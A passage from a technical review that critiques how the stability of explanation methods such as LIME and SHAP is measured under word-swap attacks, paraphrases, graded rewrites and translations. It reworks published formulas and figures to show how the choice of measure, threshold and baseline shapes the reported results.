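The last value matches the 28.9% that Burger and colleagues report. Jaccard gives the highest similarity because it does not account for "tennis" rising from seventh place to first, which is surely the most important change in this explanation.

When the list includes every content word in the text, as it does here, the explanation has no effect on the Jaccard index. Two runs of LIME on the same text would always score 1, however much the order changed. On an edited text, the index depends only on how many words the search replaced.

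Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, had earlier chosen RBO for XAIFooler, their search for word replacements that change LIME's explanations. They wanted a measure that gives more influence to high ranks, allows features to carry different weights, and accepts lists with different words and lengths, and they found that only RBO did all three. However, RBO's weights come from the ranks, not from LIME's scores, so it treats a fall from first to second place the same way whether the two words scored 2.60 and 2.59 or 2.60 and 0.01.

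### From 0.75 to 0.10

*Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a symptom checker, in which a patient reports heartburn, choking while eating, stomach pain and vomiting. The search changed one "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked". LIME's top six words changed from "heartburn, eat, vomit, choking, feel, lot" to "heartburn, choking, puked, eat, like, pain".

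| Measure | Plain | Weighted by LIME's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Footrule | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kendall | 0.10 | 0.48 |

RBO is 0.75, 0.69 and 0.74 for $p$ of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. With a 60% cut-off, this pair of explanations would count as stable under RBO but badly unstable under Kendall.

But 0.10 is not a Kendall similarity. The formula printed in the 2025 paper is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\min(|A|,|B|)}\mathbb{1}\big[A[i]\neq B[i]\big]+\big||A|-|B|\big|$$

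This formula adds 1 for every position where the two lists have different words, then adds the difference in their lengths. It doesn't compare the relative order of pairs of words. The 2024 paper has nearly the same formula.

The published score fits this formula exactly. The original text has nine content words and the edited one has ten, because it adds "lots" and keeps "lot". If only "heartburn" kept its position, the distance is 8 + 1 = 9 out of 10, which gives a similarity of 0.10. Four words appear in both top-six lists if "puked" counts as "vomit". Three of the six pairs these words form are inverted, so Kendall's distance would give a similarity of 0.5.

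Counting matching positions makes the measure very sensitive to a single move. If the last word of a ten-word list moves to the top, every other word shifts down one place and no position matches, so the similarity is 0. The Kendall similarity is still 0.8, because only 9 of the 45 pairs are inverted. In the dogs example, the printed formula gives 1/8, or 0.125. A random shuffle of eight words would be expected to score the same, because it leaves one word in place on average.

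The order of unimportant words can dominate Kendall's distance, just as it can dominate rank correlation. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) compared Integrated Gradients with a gradient-based version of SHAP on DistilBERT. Depending on the dataset, agreement was 0.29 to 0.42 by Kendall's correlation and 0.54 to 0.71 by Pearson's.

Jukić and colleagues take the higher figures as better estimates of agreement, but a single dominant word can produce a high Pearson correlation by itself. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) found low agreement between explainers on DistilBERT with Kendall's correlation and report similar results with Pearson's. The order of unimportant words is therefore unlikely to explain all of the disagreement.

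### Nine measures and four thresholds

The main experiment, reported in both the 2024 and 2025 papers, used XAIFooler's search on DistilBERT classifiers. One dataset contained tweets labelled for gender bias, averaging 11 words, and the other contained symptom descriptions, averaging 29. An attack succeeded if it reduced the similarity between the two explanations to below a threshold of 30, 40, 50 or 60% without changing the label. Burger and colleagues ran 50 attacks for each combination of measure and threshold, or 1,800 per dataset. They left out long film reviews, which would have taken about 125 days on one graphics card.

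The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded at the strictest and the most lenient threshold:

| Measure | Tweets, 30% | Tweets, 60% | Symptoms, 30% | Symptoms, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall, as printed | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Kendall, weighted | 52 | 81 | 42 | 84 |
| Footrule | 14 | 100 | 18 | 100 |
| Footrule, weighted | 2 | 69 | 4 | 94 |
| Jaccard | 2 | 100 | 6 | 100 |
| Jaccard, weighted | 0 | 5 | 0 | 14 |
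| RBO, $p=0.5$ | 12 | 40 | 6 | 24 |
| RBO, $p=0.7$ | 0 | 40 | 2 | 30 |
| RBO, $p=0.9$ | 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 |

Every row uses the same explainer, classifier and type of search, but the success rate on tweets at the 60% threshold ranges from 5% to 100%. A researcher could therefore make LIME look very fragile or very robust by choosing which row to report.

Burger and colleagues conclude that Kendall's measure is useless here because LIME's own randomness is enough to trigger it. They are probably right about the measure they ran, but their experiment doesn't test Kendall's distance. Two random orderings have an average Kendall similarity of 50%, so an attack would have to invert more than 70% of the pairs to bring the similarity below 30%. It is hard to believe that nearly every attack did that.

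A 30% threshold means different things under different measures. For eight words in random order, the average similarity is 0.125 by the printed formula, about 0.34 by the footrule and 0.5 by Kendall's distance. Each threshold would be more informative if it were set relative to the scores that random orderings and repeated runs produce under that measure.

The success rate under weighted Jaccard is also low because XAIFooler does not replace the highest-ranked words. This version of Jaccard weights each word by its LIME score in the original explanation. In the dogs example, "dogs" and "balls" carry 79% of the total weight, so if the search cannot replace them, the weighted overlap can hardly fall below that level, however much the ranking changes. The success rate also depends on the strength of the search. In *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate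 Search Methods*, Burger and Walter (2025) tried a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines a small population of edited texts. On 20 tweets, it raised the success rate under weighted Jaccard at the 60% threshold from 0 to 29%.

On each dataset, RBO with $p=0.5$ has the same success rate at the 50% threshold as at the 60% threshold, because no score can fall between 0.5 and about 0.69. The first place carries half the total weight, so the score cannot exceed 0.5 if the two top words differ. If they are the same, every depth has at least that word in common, and the score cannot fall below about 0.69. At these two thresholds, the measure therefore only tests whether the top word changed, which it did in 40% of the tweets and 24% of the symptom descriptions. The 0.75 in the heartburn example also mostly reflects that "heartburn" stayed first.

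Burger and colleagues attribute the low success rates at $p=0.9$ to the need to move the top few words far down the list. But a high $p$ spreads the weight over many ranks, and the two explanations inevitably share most of their words further down the lists. The dogs example scores 0.69 even though its top word is new.

The 2024 paper is the better source for the RBO formula, because the version printed in 2025 omits the first term. Without that term, two identical lists of eight words score only 0.57 with $p=0.9$. This is below the 60% threshold, so an attack that left the explanation unchanged would count as successful.

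### The noise in LIME itself

In 2023, Burger and colleagues measured the noise from LIME's random sampling. They varied the number of shortened copies of the text from 1,000 to 7,000 and compared each explanation with the one from the default of 5,000. The average similarity was 84.0% for symptom descriptions, 82.0% for tweets and 71.5% for film reviews, which average 230 tokens. Longer texts need more copies because LIME has more words to score. Sinha and colleagues had used only 500 copies in earlier experiments, and Burger and colleagues argue that this greatly exaggerated LIME's instability.

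They also recorded how many of the top-ranked words stayed near the top when the text was unchanged, when random words were swapped for near neighbours, and when XAIFooler chose the replacements. These are the percentages for BERT:

| Texts | Words compared | Unchanged text | Random replacements | XAIFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | top 5 | 83 | 80 | 72 |
| Symptoms | top 3 | 85 | 80 | 74 |
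| Tweets | top 2 | 87 | 75 | 71 |

In film reviews, 17% of the top words dropped out of the top five with no edit (the first column of results), compared with 28% after XAIFooler's edits. Noise and edits don't simply add up, so subtracting one figure from the other doesn't give the exact effect of the edits, but well over half of the apparent instability would have occurred without them. On tweets, the share is a little under half.

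This baseline is odd, though, because in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, more top words stayed in the list after one of the experiment's other searches than after a rerun on the unchanged text. That search chose replacements by how far they moved the "centre of mass" of LIME's scores, and editing a text should not make LIME less noisy. The baseline may have included runs with different numbers of copies, as in the first test, or the searches may have reused the same random seed. A rerun is a fair baseline only if it uses the same settings as the comparison it is meant to correct.

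A single rerun is also too weak a control for a search. XAIFooler explains many candidate texts and keeps the one with the lowest similarity, so it selects for random variation in the explanations as well as for damaging word changes. Suppose a rerun on an unchanged text has a 5% chance of falling below the threshold. In 50 independent reruns, the chance that at least one does so is 92%. The search result should therefore be compared with the lowest similarity among as many reruns as the search had candidates. An alternative that takes less computation is to explain the original and the chosen text again after the search, using fresh random samples, and report only the new score.

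Burger and colleagues say that thresholds near 70% come close to LIME's natural variation for some datasets and settings. They do not report how often a rerun alone would pass each threshold under each of the nine measures. They could have measured this by explaining each unedited text twice, which would have taken far less computation than the attacks. A deterministic explainer, such as Integrated Gradients, doesn't need this baseline.

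### Giving credit for synonyms

All four measures compare words by their spelling. When "puked" replaces "vomit", they count "vomit" as removed and "puked" as added, although LIME ranked both words third with nearly equal scores (0.35 and 0.34). The 2025 paper proposes synonymity weighting to correct this.

The method first matches each replaced word to its replacement. This is easy because the search replaces one word at a time and can keep a record. A word without a partner receives a penalty. Next, a function $\mathrm{Syn}(a,b)$ gives every matched pair a value from 0 to 1, with 1 for identical words. Burger and colleagues use the cosine similarity of the two words' GloVe embeddings, which are lists of 25 numbers learned from tweets. They then modify the measures:

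- Jaccard adds $\mathrm{Syn}(a,b)$ to the number of shared words for each matched pair.
- The printed Kendall formula multiplies a mismatch by $1-\mathrm{Syn}(a,b)$ if the two matched words are at the same position.
- The footrule replaces the penalty for a missing word with $|i-j|/\mathrm{Syn}(a,b)$, the number of places between the two words divided by their similarity, up to a maximum of $n-1$.
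- RBO adds $\mathrm{Syn}(a,b)$ to the overlap at every depth that includes both words.

If "play" and "toy" have a similarity of 0.8, Jaccard in the dogs example rises from 0.78 to 0.87, the footrule from 0.44 to 0.56, RBO with $p=0.9$ from 0.69 to 0.75, and the printed Kendall formula from 0.125 to 0.225. RBO with $p=0.5$ stays at 0.29 because the replaced word is only sixth on the list.

Two of the formulas don't account for word similarity as one would want. A perfect synonym still lowers Jaccard, because the denominator counts both spellings. The footrule divides the difference in rank by the similarity between the words, so it gives zero for "play" and "toy", which are both in sixth place. It would also give zero if the search had replaced "play" with "frog", as long as "frog" came sixth and its similarity to "play" was above zero.

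Burger and colleagues applied the new measures to the attacks that had already succeeded. This is how the success rates changed at the 50% threshold, in per cent:

| Measure | Tweets, before | Tweets, after | Symptoms, before | Symptoms, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 88 | 0 | 98 | 8 |
| Footrule | 83 | 2 | 92 | 0 |
| Kendall, as printed | 100 | 86 | 100 | 96 |
| RBO, $p=0.5$ | 40 | 40 | 24 | 24 |
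| RBO, $p=0.7$ | 28 | 14 | 20 | 12 |
| RBO, $p=0.9$ | 7 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

They conclude that the Jaccard and footrule results reflected properties of the measures, not changes in the meaning of the explanation. The collapse is real, but much of it follows from the design, because the search stops as soon as it crosses the threshold. Under Jaccard, successful attacks at the 60% threshold ended at an average similarity of about 0.55, so even a small credit raises many of them back above the threshold. A fairer test would have the search target the weighted measure from the start.

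Even that test would show little about LIME if it used the Jaccard index. When the lists are complete and of equal length, the index depends on how many words the search replaces, not on how LIME ranks them. The search has to replace a third of the content words to lower the plain index to 0.5, or 71% of them if every replacement receives a credit of 0.8.

The printed Kendall formula barely improves because most of its mismatches involve unreplaced words that moved up or down a place, and crediting synonyms does not help with these. The results for RBO with $p=0.5$ do not change, which shows that the changes of top word remain after the correction, as expected when the search leaves the highest-ranked words alone. In one symptom description, the genetic algorithm only changed "really sick" to "truly sick", and the score fell to 49.1%, which means that a different word came first. It is unknown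 whether a rerun would also have changed the top word in these texts.

### What the credit can hide

One could object that synonymity weighting hides cases where a classifier treats two synonyms very differently, which a consistency metric should reveal. The dogs text supports this objection. In a more heavily edited version, the search also replaced "love" with "adore", "helpful" with "useful" and "fetching" with "fetches". "Useful" scored 0.49, close to the 0.44 for "helpful", but "fetches" scored 0.02 and ranked last, whereas "fetching" had scored 0.39 and ranked fourth. Either the classifier responds to the form of the verb or LIME has misjudged the verb's importance, and both are worth knowing. Weighted Jaccard would give the two pairs about the same credit, because the credit depends only on how similar the words are. If each of the four replacements gets a credit of 0.8, the index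 rises from 0.33 to 0.60.

The weighted footrule handles this case better. It divides the four-place difference in rank between "fetching" and "fetches" by 0.8, which gives five, so the fall in rank still lowers the similarity.

The weighting also gives credit to words that are not synonyms. Burger and Walter report an edit that moves a patient's rash from the knees to the hips. The search accepted it because the two words are close in the embedding space, and GloVe may well place them close together too. Burger and colleagues intend "good" and "bad" to have a synonymity of zero, but ordinary embeddings often put antonyms near each other. The weighting can therefore understate a change in the explanation that the change in meaning fully justified.

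Both problems come from using one number to measure both whether two words are interchangeable and whether the explanation changed. Whether "hips" can stand in for "knees" should determine whether the pair of texts belongs in the test. If it does, the record of replacements shows which scores to compare. Ivankay and colleagues compare those scores directly, which makes synonym credit unnecessary. A word counts as stable if it keeps its score and as changed if it loses it, regardless of spelling.

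LIME complicates this solution because it usually gives all occurrences of a word a single score. In a tweet from the 2023 study, XAIFooler changed "think" to "thinking", which was already in the text, and "thinking" rose from fifth place to first. LIME then deleted both occurrences together, so part of the rise may come from deleting two words instead of one. Scoring each occurrence separately would remove this effect and keep the two lists the same length.

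## Paraphrases and graded rewrites of text

A word-swapping search records which words it replaced, but an ordinary paraphrase comes with no such record. Measuring consistency across paraphrases therefore requires deciding how to match the words and which explanations to compare.

### The Explanation Stability Score

*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, by Sakib, Wang and colleagues, defines the Explanation Stability Score (ESS) as the average cosine similarity between the SHAP maps of texts with the same label:

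$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,x')}\cos\big(E(f,x),\,E(f,x')\big)$$

The sum covers all $N$ such pairs, so 100 positive reviews contribute 4,950. To paraphrase a text, Sakib and colleagues replaced each word with a WordNet synonym with a probability of 20%. They computed the score once for the original texts and once for the altered ones. These are the results on the test sets of SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) and IMDB (full reviews):

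| Model | Dataset | Original | Paraphrased | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SST-2 | 0.1097 | 0.0945 | −14% |
| | IMDB | 0.1493 | 0.1342 | −10% |
| RoBERTa | SST-2 | 0.1995 | 0.1792 | −10% |
| | IMDB | 0.1893 | 0.1698 | −10% |
| DistilBERT | SST-2 | 0.0061 | 0.0047 | −23% |
| | IMDB | 0.0117 | 0.0099 | −15% |

Sakib and colleagues conclude that DistilBERT's explanations withstood paraphrasing better than those of the other two models, but their scores fell most relative to their starting values. They fell least in absolute terms only because they started close to zero.

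They read an ESS near 1 as consistent reasoning and an ESS near 0 as inconsistent, but two reviews with the same label need not be similar. "A great film" and "I laughed from start to finish" are both positive, and a faithful explainer should mark different words in each. A low ESS may only mean that people praise films in many ways. They also pair texts by true label, where one is available, rather than by the model's prediction, so the model may have misclassified one of the two texts.

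The comparison also seems flawed. Cosine similarity multiplies two lists entry by entry, but the paper describes no step that first matches the words. It mentions only that the tokenizer pads and truncates the texts. The score therefore appears to compare the third token of one review with the third token of another, whatever those tokens are.

Suppose an explainer scores "great" as 1 and every other word as 0 in both "A great film" and "This is a great film". The first map is 0, 1, 0, followed by two zeros of padding, and the second is 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. Their cosine similarity is 0 when compared by position, but 1 when "great" is matched with "great". Comparing by position can also overstate similarity. "My favourite actor" may well have the map 0, 1, 0, which would give it a similarity of 1 with "A great film", although the two texts have no words in common.

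Sakib and colleagues' algorithm computes a separate score for each condition, so it appears to pair originals with originals and paraphrases with paraphrases. Matching words by position would have been reasonable if they had compared each text with its own paraphrase, because replacing single words leaves most of the others in place. There are exceptions, such as when WordNet offers "motion picture" for "film", which shifts every word after it.

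That makes the drop from 0.1097 to 0.0945 hard to interpret. For example, if two positive reviews both have the map 0, 1, 0, 0 and their paraphrases both have the map 0, 0, 0, 1, ESS is 1 before and after paraphrasing, even though the original and paraphrased maps don't overlap. A small change in ESS can therefore occur whether the explanations barely moved or changed completely.

Same-label pairs would still make a useful baseline. If the aligned similarity were 0.8 between a text and its paraphrase but 0.1 between unrelated texts with the same label, such as two arbitrary positive reviews, one could say that the explainer produces far more similar explanations for paraphrases.

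There are also reasons to doubt the SHAP maps. Sakib and colleagues allowed 100 runs of the model per text, which for a review of more than 100 tokens is too few even to remove each token once. Their check of faithfulness masks the five highest-scoring tokens and records how far the model's confidence drops. On the SST-2 test set, the value is 0.0199 for BERT and 0.0025 for RoBERTa. One would expect far more from masking the five most important tokens of a single sentence. (Elsewhere, the paper describes this measure as a correlation between SHAP sums and the model's output, but a correlation of 0.02 would be no more reassuring.)

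### Rewrites of human and machine-written text

Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, compared each text with its own rewrites. They used 305 answers of 50 to 150 words, some by people and some by ChatGPT, and three detectors that classify a text as human or machine-written. Two are fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, and the third, DetectGPT, needs no training on labelled texts. Besides SHAP and LIME, they tested Anchor, which looks for a small set of words that keeps the detector's decision mostly unchanged when the rest of the text varies.

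The experiment used T5, a small language model, to replace one randomly chosen token in each text with new text of any length. Random replacement tokens were considered, but they made the text look human to the detectors. Each text had five rewrites, all with the same predicted label as the original, and the explanations were compared only on the parts that the texts shared. This avoids ESS's problem with position, since the unchanged words before and after the edit are easy to match, but it also ignores the score of the new words.

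For a second test, Schoenegger and colleagues created pairs of similar texts with different labels. They deleted one token at a time from the end of a text, each time having another language model write a new ending, until the label flipped. They dropped pairs in which more than half of the text had changed. A good explanation of the new label should give the new ending a higher average score than the old ending had. They also expected the new ending to score higher than the part both texts share.

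The first two columns of the table use Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical explanations and 0 at chance level. The last two show the share of pairs that met the expectation.

| Explainer | Same text, run again | Rewrites with the same label | New ending above old ending | New ending above shared part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.695 | 0.596 | 0.799 | 0.774 |
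| LIME | 0.136 | 0.394 | 0.598 | 0.587 |
| Anchor | 0.160 | 0.210 | 0.512 | 0.289 |
| Random scores | −0.167 | −0.139 | 0.486 | 0.498 |

SHAP ranks first throughout, but its averages obscure large differences between detectors. On rewrites, its alpha was 0.896 and 0.812 for the two RoBERTa detectors and 0.081 for DetectGPT. Rewriting probably did not cause the low DetectGPT figure, because the explanations were about as unstable when SHAP was rerun on unchanged text. SHAP gave identical results on every rerun with the RoBERTa detectors, so its rerun average of 0.695 across the three detectors implies an alpha of about 0.085 for DetectGPT. DetectGPT uses random sampling, and Schoenegger and colleagues had cut its samples from 100 to 5 to save time.

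LIME's explanations agreed better across rewritten texts than across reruns on the same text, and Burger and colleagues' results show the same odd pattern. The two tests must have differed in more than whether the text was edited, so the 0.394 and the 0.136 aren't comparable.

A perfect explainer can fail a test that compares the new ending with the shared part. Suppose a detector adds up a score per word, and a positive total means "human". Four shared words contribute 0.2 each and two words at the end contribute −0.5 each, so the total is −0.2 and the label is "machine". A new ending whose two words contribute 0.1 each raises the total to 1.0 and flips the label. The new ending's average of 0.1 is above the old ending's −0.5, as it should be, but below the shared part's 0.2. Comparing the two endings is therefore the better test.

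This test can also underrepresent one class of text. For one of the RoBERTa detectors, only nine texts it labelled human produced a usable pair, compared with 153 it labelled machine-written.

### What the label filter does to the score

Discarding rewrites that flip the label biases a consistency score, and the direction depends on what the score is supposed to estimate. Take 100 rewrites of texts that a detector labels with a confidence of 0.95:

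| Effect on the detector | Rewrites | Agreement between explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence hardly changes | 60 | 0.9 |
| Confidence falls to 0.55 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Label flips | 20 | 0.2 |

The average consistency score over all 100 rewrites is 0.68. Excluding the rewrites that flipped the prediction raises it to 0.80, which overstates how consistent explanations are when people reword a text. But the average is 0.90 for rewrites that the detector treats alike. The filtered score is lower because it still includes the 20 texts on which confidence fell sharply. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge this second effect. Reporting the share of discarded rewrites and grouping the rest by change in confidence would reveal both effects.

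The share of discarded pairs can be large. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 language models, including GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, on paraphrased factual and mathematical questions. Models gave conflicting results on up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases, for example by answering one version correctly and another incorrectly. Average accuracy usually changed by less than five percentage points, so an overall score hardly shows the instability. The share of discarded pairs would be lower than 47%, since a set of five questions with one differing answer still has six agreeing pairs out of ten.

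Faghih and colleagues used a stricter procedure for making paraphrases than the explanation studies did. They generated candidates with GPT-4.1-mini and removed any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. They then used GPT-4.1-mini to check whether the two questions were requests for exactly the same information, and a separate model to check that each question implied the other. Human annotators agreed with the result for 92 to 98% of about 1,250 pairs.

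One weakness is that GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, judged them, and was one of the 13 models under test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which studies verbal descriptions of a language model's internal features, warns that stability may look better than it is if the paraphrasing and scoring models share biases. The human check reduces the risk that the questions differ in meaning, but questions in its own phrasing may still be easier for GPT-4.1-mini to answer.

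### Paraphrased conversations

An explanation of a conversation can score whole turns instead of words. If someone rewords the third message, it is still the third message, so we can compare its scores before and after the change without aligning individual words.

Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, trained a model called MTAG-Probe to find the user turns, and the passages within them, that led an AI assistant to give an unsafe response. Unlike SHAP or LIME, it does not query the assistant. To create the training labels, the researchers replaced a turn or passage with neutral text, replayed the conversation, and counted the original as evidence if the response's unsafe score fell by at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

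Subramanian and colleagues tested robustness by paraphrasing every user turn, leaving the assistant's replies and the evidence labels unchanged. They measured accuracy with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how much of what the model marks is evidence) and recall (how much of the evidence it marks). Turn-level F1 fell 15 points, from 61.9 to 46.9 (95% interval for the drop: 8.9 to 21.5 points), while passage-level F1 fell only from 91.4 to 88.0. They conclude that finding the right turn is sensitive to wording, while finding the right passage within a turn is fairly robust.

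The result for turns is convincing evidence of a loss of accuracy, but F1 doesn't measure consistency. If four turns are evidence and the model marks the first two before paraphrasing and the last two afterwards, F1 is 0.67 both times even though the two explanations share no turns. Spearman's correlation between the turn scores before and after paraphrasing measures consistency more directly, and it averaged only 0.419.

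Part of that change may be correct, because the labels record which turns mattered in the original wording, and a paraphrase can make one turn more persuasive and another less so. Repeating the replacement experiment on the paraphrased conversations would show whether different turns matter after paraphrasing.

I would put little weight on the stability of the passages.

 

In a related comparison on 99 of the test conversations, 82.4% of the scored characters were evidence. At that rate, a model that marked every character would reach an F1 of about 90, so values of 91.4 and 88.0 do little to show whether MTAG-Probe still finds the right passage.

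### Paraphrase and large language models

Most direct tests of explanations on larger models are small. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) added one token to the end of each of ten prompts per model and compared the sets of important tokens before and after. The Jaccard index averaged 0.62 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and 0.45 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. If each set had ten tokens, an index of 0.45 would mean that about six appeared in both sets. Ten prompts are too few to rank the models, and an extra token is a much milder change than a paraphrase.

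Even a perfect explainer might have to change its explanation when a prompt is reworded. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) asked Llama-3.2-3B to count repeated tokens, using several phrasings of the same instruction. The "how many" and "tally" phrasings both produced the correct answer, 10. But at the input to one late layer, the model's internal state corresponded to 10 for the first phrasing and 8 for the second. The model reached the same answer in different ways, and an explanation that reflected this difference would look inconsistent. This evidence comes from one small model and one task.

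Prompts can also contain their own paraphrases, for instance when a user repeats an instruction in other words. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a score for this situation. They call it RISE, though it has nothing to do with the image explainer of that name. It divides the prompt into blocks $C_1,\dots,C_m$, such as instructions or retrieved documents, and measures how much information each block gives about the output $T$ once all the others are known:

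$$\Delta_i=I(C_i;\,T\mid C_{\setminus i})$$

Each block's score is its share of the total. The formula is meant to stop repetition from inflating a block's importance, and it does, but it also gives two exact copies a score of zero, because neither adds anything once the other is known. The paper states this as a corollary. It also states that adding a redundant block leaves the original blocks' scores unchanged, which cannot be true when the new block is a copy of the decisive one. The decisive block's score would fall from a high value to zero while the output stayed the same. A close paraphrase would have nearly the same effect, so a consistency test for this score should include prompts that contain the same information twice.

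### Can a text change its meaning by degrees?

All these tests compare a text with rewrites that should mean the same thing. The semantic continuity metric of Huang and colleagues instead needs a series of inputs that moves from one class to another. Each step must have a number, and the probability that a judge assigns to the second class must rise at every step. A handful of texts in a reliable order would meet this requirement, so the text doesn't have to vary continuously.

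One way to make a graded series of reviews is to fill the gap in "The film was …" with "excellent", "good", "decent", "mediocre", "poor" and "terrible", an order most readers would agree on. But a perfect judge would be certain that "excellent" and "good" are both positive, so the probability of a negative review would be zero for both. "Good" is weaker praise, but it doesn't leave the judge unsure about the class as a face with half-drawn glasses does. One solution is to replace the probability with readers' average rating of how negative each review is, rescaled from 0 to 1.

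The explanations raise a further difficulty. Suppose the explainer is Integrated Gradients, the baseline has a confidence of 0.50 in Negative, and only the last word contributes anything. Because the scores must add up to the difference from the baseline, the last word's score is the confidence minus 0.50. With made-up but plausible confidences, the series looks like this:

| Last word | Confidence in Negative | Score of the word | Distance from "excellent" | Distance without signs |
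|---|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 0.02 | −0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| good | 0.05 | −0.45 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| decent | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| mediocre | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| poor | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| terrible | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

With signed scores, Kendall's correlation between the distances and the confidence is necessarily 1, because each distance is just the rise in confidence. The series cannot distinguish a good explainer from a bad one when there is only one word for the explanation to mark.

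Without signs, "terrible" looks almost the same as "excellent" because both words matter a great deal. Kendall's correlation drops to 0.07, though nothing is wrong with the explainer. Even this value is inflated, because the reference text is always at distance zero from itself, which automatically puts 5 of the 15 pairs in the right order. An explainer with random distances would therefore average 0.33. Leaving out the reference lowers the correlation from 0.07 to −0.4. In a series of 21 images, the automatically correct pairs add only about 0.1, but short text series should exclude the reference.

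Intensifiers such as "slightly poor", "very poor" and "extremely poor" would give finer steps, but they add a word, which splits the attribution between two words. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) ranked neighbouring words by attention in ten copies of a language model with slightly altered weights. The order of "extremely" and "poor" flipped half the time. Attention weights are not SHAP values, and far fewer pairs were unstable between copies fine-tuned normally (14.5%, against 88% for the altered copies). Still, a saliency distance over such a series would partly measure how the explainer happened to divide the attribution.

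Counterfactual edits, which change a text just enough to reverse its meaning or label, supply the two ends of a series but not the middle. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026), for example, describes ProbVAA, a set of political statements, each paired with paraphrases and with negated or opposite versions. Making the edits one at a time sometimes produces steps in between, but turning "good, not boring" into "boring, not good" this way passes through the contradictory "boring, not boring". The new endings in the detector study don't form a series either, because the language model writes a new one at every length, and each isn't necessarily closer to the other class than the last.

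A language model with an adjustable sentiment setting seems closer to the image sliders. With sampling switched off, it returns one text per setting, as the definition requires. But the setting is continuous and text is discrete, so one small increase may leave the text unchanged and the next may rewrite it entirely. The setting specifies only the requested sentiment, so someone still has to check that each new text is more negative than the last and that the plot, length and style have not changed.

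Interpolation between sentences has a similar weakness. One can encode a positive and a negative review as vectors, take evenly spaced points between them, and decode each point into text. The points are in order, but the meanings of the decoded sentences may not be. If one feeds the points straight to the classifier instead, judges have no text to read and cannot confirm the order.

Human similarity ratings measure how far a sentence is from the reference, not how far it has moved towards the other class. "The film was long" and "The book was excellent" might be rated equally similar to "The film was excellent", although only the first removes the praise. Asking raters how negative each text is would be better, but detecting small differences takes many raters. If 21 reviews are evenly spaced from one to five stars, neighbouring reviews differ by 0.2 stars. If ratings of the same text have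 a standard deviation of one star, and different people rate each text, an 80% chance of detecting one such difference requires about 390 raters per text.

A more promising series gives the explanation several places to change:

"The acting is excellent, the script is excellent, the music is excellent, the editing is excellent and the ending is excellent."

If a review uses "excellent" five times, replacing one instance at a time with "terrible" produces a series of six reviews, including the original. Each step changes only one compliment into a complaint, so the order is clear without a rating study. If the tokenizer keeps both words whole, every word stays in its position and the explanation maps need no alignment. For smaller steps, each adjective can move through a six-word scale from "excellent" to "terrible" before the next one changes, which gives 25 steps.

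This series can also detect an explainer that only repeats the classifier's confidence, like the one with uniform grey maps. When only the word about the music has changed, most of the change in the map should be in that clause, and an even change across the whole review would reveal such an explainer. In the six-review version, the clauses can change in 120 orders, but these involve only 32 distinct reviews, so an experimenter could run them all and check that the result does not depend on which clause changes first.

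Nobody writes reviews like this, so a classifier trained on ordinary reviews may respond strangely to five identical clauses. Training it on some of these templates would help, but the result would then hold for rather artificial text.

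## Translations as similar inputs

Translations avoid some of the trouble with paraphrases because large collections of translated sentences already exist, as does software that matches the words of a sentence to those of its translation. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, used both to test explainers on models that accept many languages. If such a model treats a sentence and its translation alike, a faithful explainer should mark corresponding words in both.

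They proposed this as an alternative to erasure tests, such as deleting the top-ranked words or keeping only those. Texts with words removed are unlike anything in the training data, so a change in the model's confidence may come from the unnatural input rather than the loss of those particular words. Later work supports this concern. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared keeping the top-ranked 20% of words with keeping random words. For one Llama 3.2 model on a sentence-pair task, the top-ranked words beat the random ones 86.4% of the time when they deleted the rest of the text, but only 42.6% of the time when they filled the gaps with words from other texts.

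### From "20 Uhr" to "8pm"

The method has four steps:

1. Run the explainer on the English text and on its translation, with the same model.
2. Link corresponding words with awesome-align, an automatic word aligner that can link one word to several.
3. For each English word, add up the scores of the foreign words linked to it.
4. Compute Spearman's correlation between the English scores and these sums.

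If $\omega_{c,j}$ is the score of word $j$ in language $c$, and $A$ is the set of links, the aligned score for English word $k$ is

$$\bar\omega_{c,k}=\sum_{j:\,(k,j)\in A}\omega_{c,j}$$

The final score averages the correlations over $M$ texts and all $C-1$ languages other than English:

$$\rho=\frac{1}{C-1}\cdot\frac{1}{M}\sum_{c\neq en}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathrm{Spearman}\big(\omega_{en}^{(i)},\,\bar\omega_{c}^{(i)}\big)$$

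Zaman and Belinkov illustrate the sum with "8pm", which German writes as "20 Uhr". Here is a full sentence with invented scores, "The train leaves at 8pm" and "Der Zug fährt um 20 Uhr ab":

| English word | Score | Linked German words | Their scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
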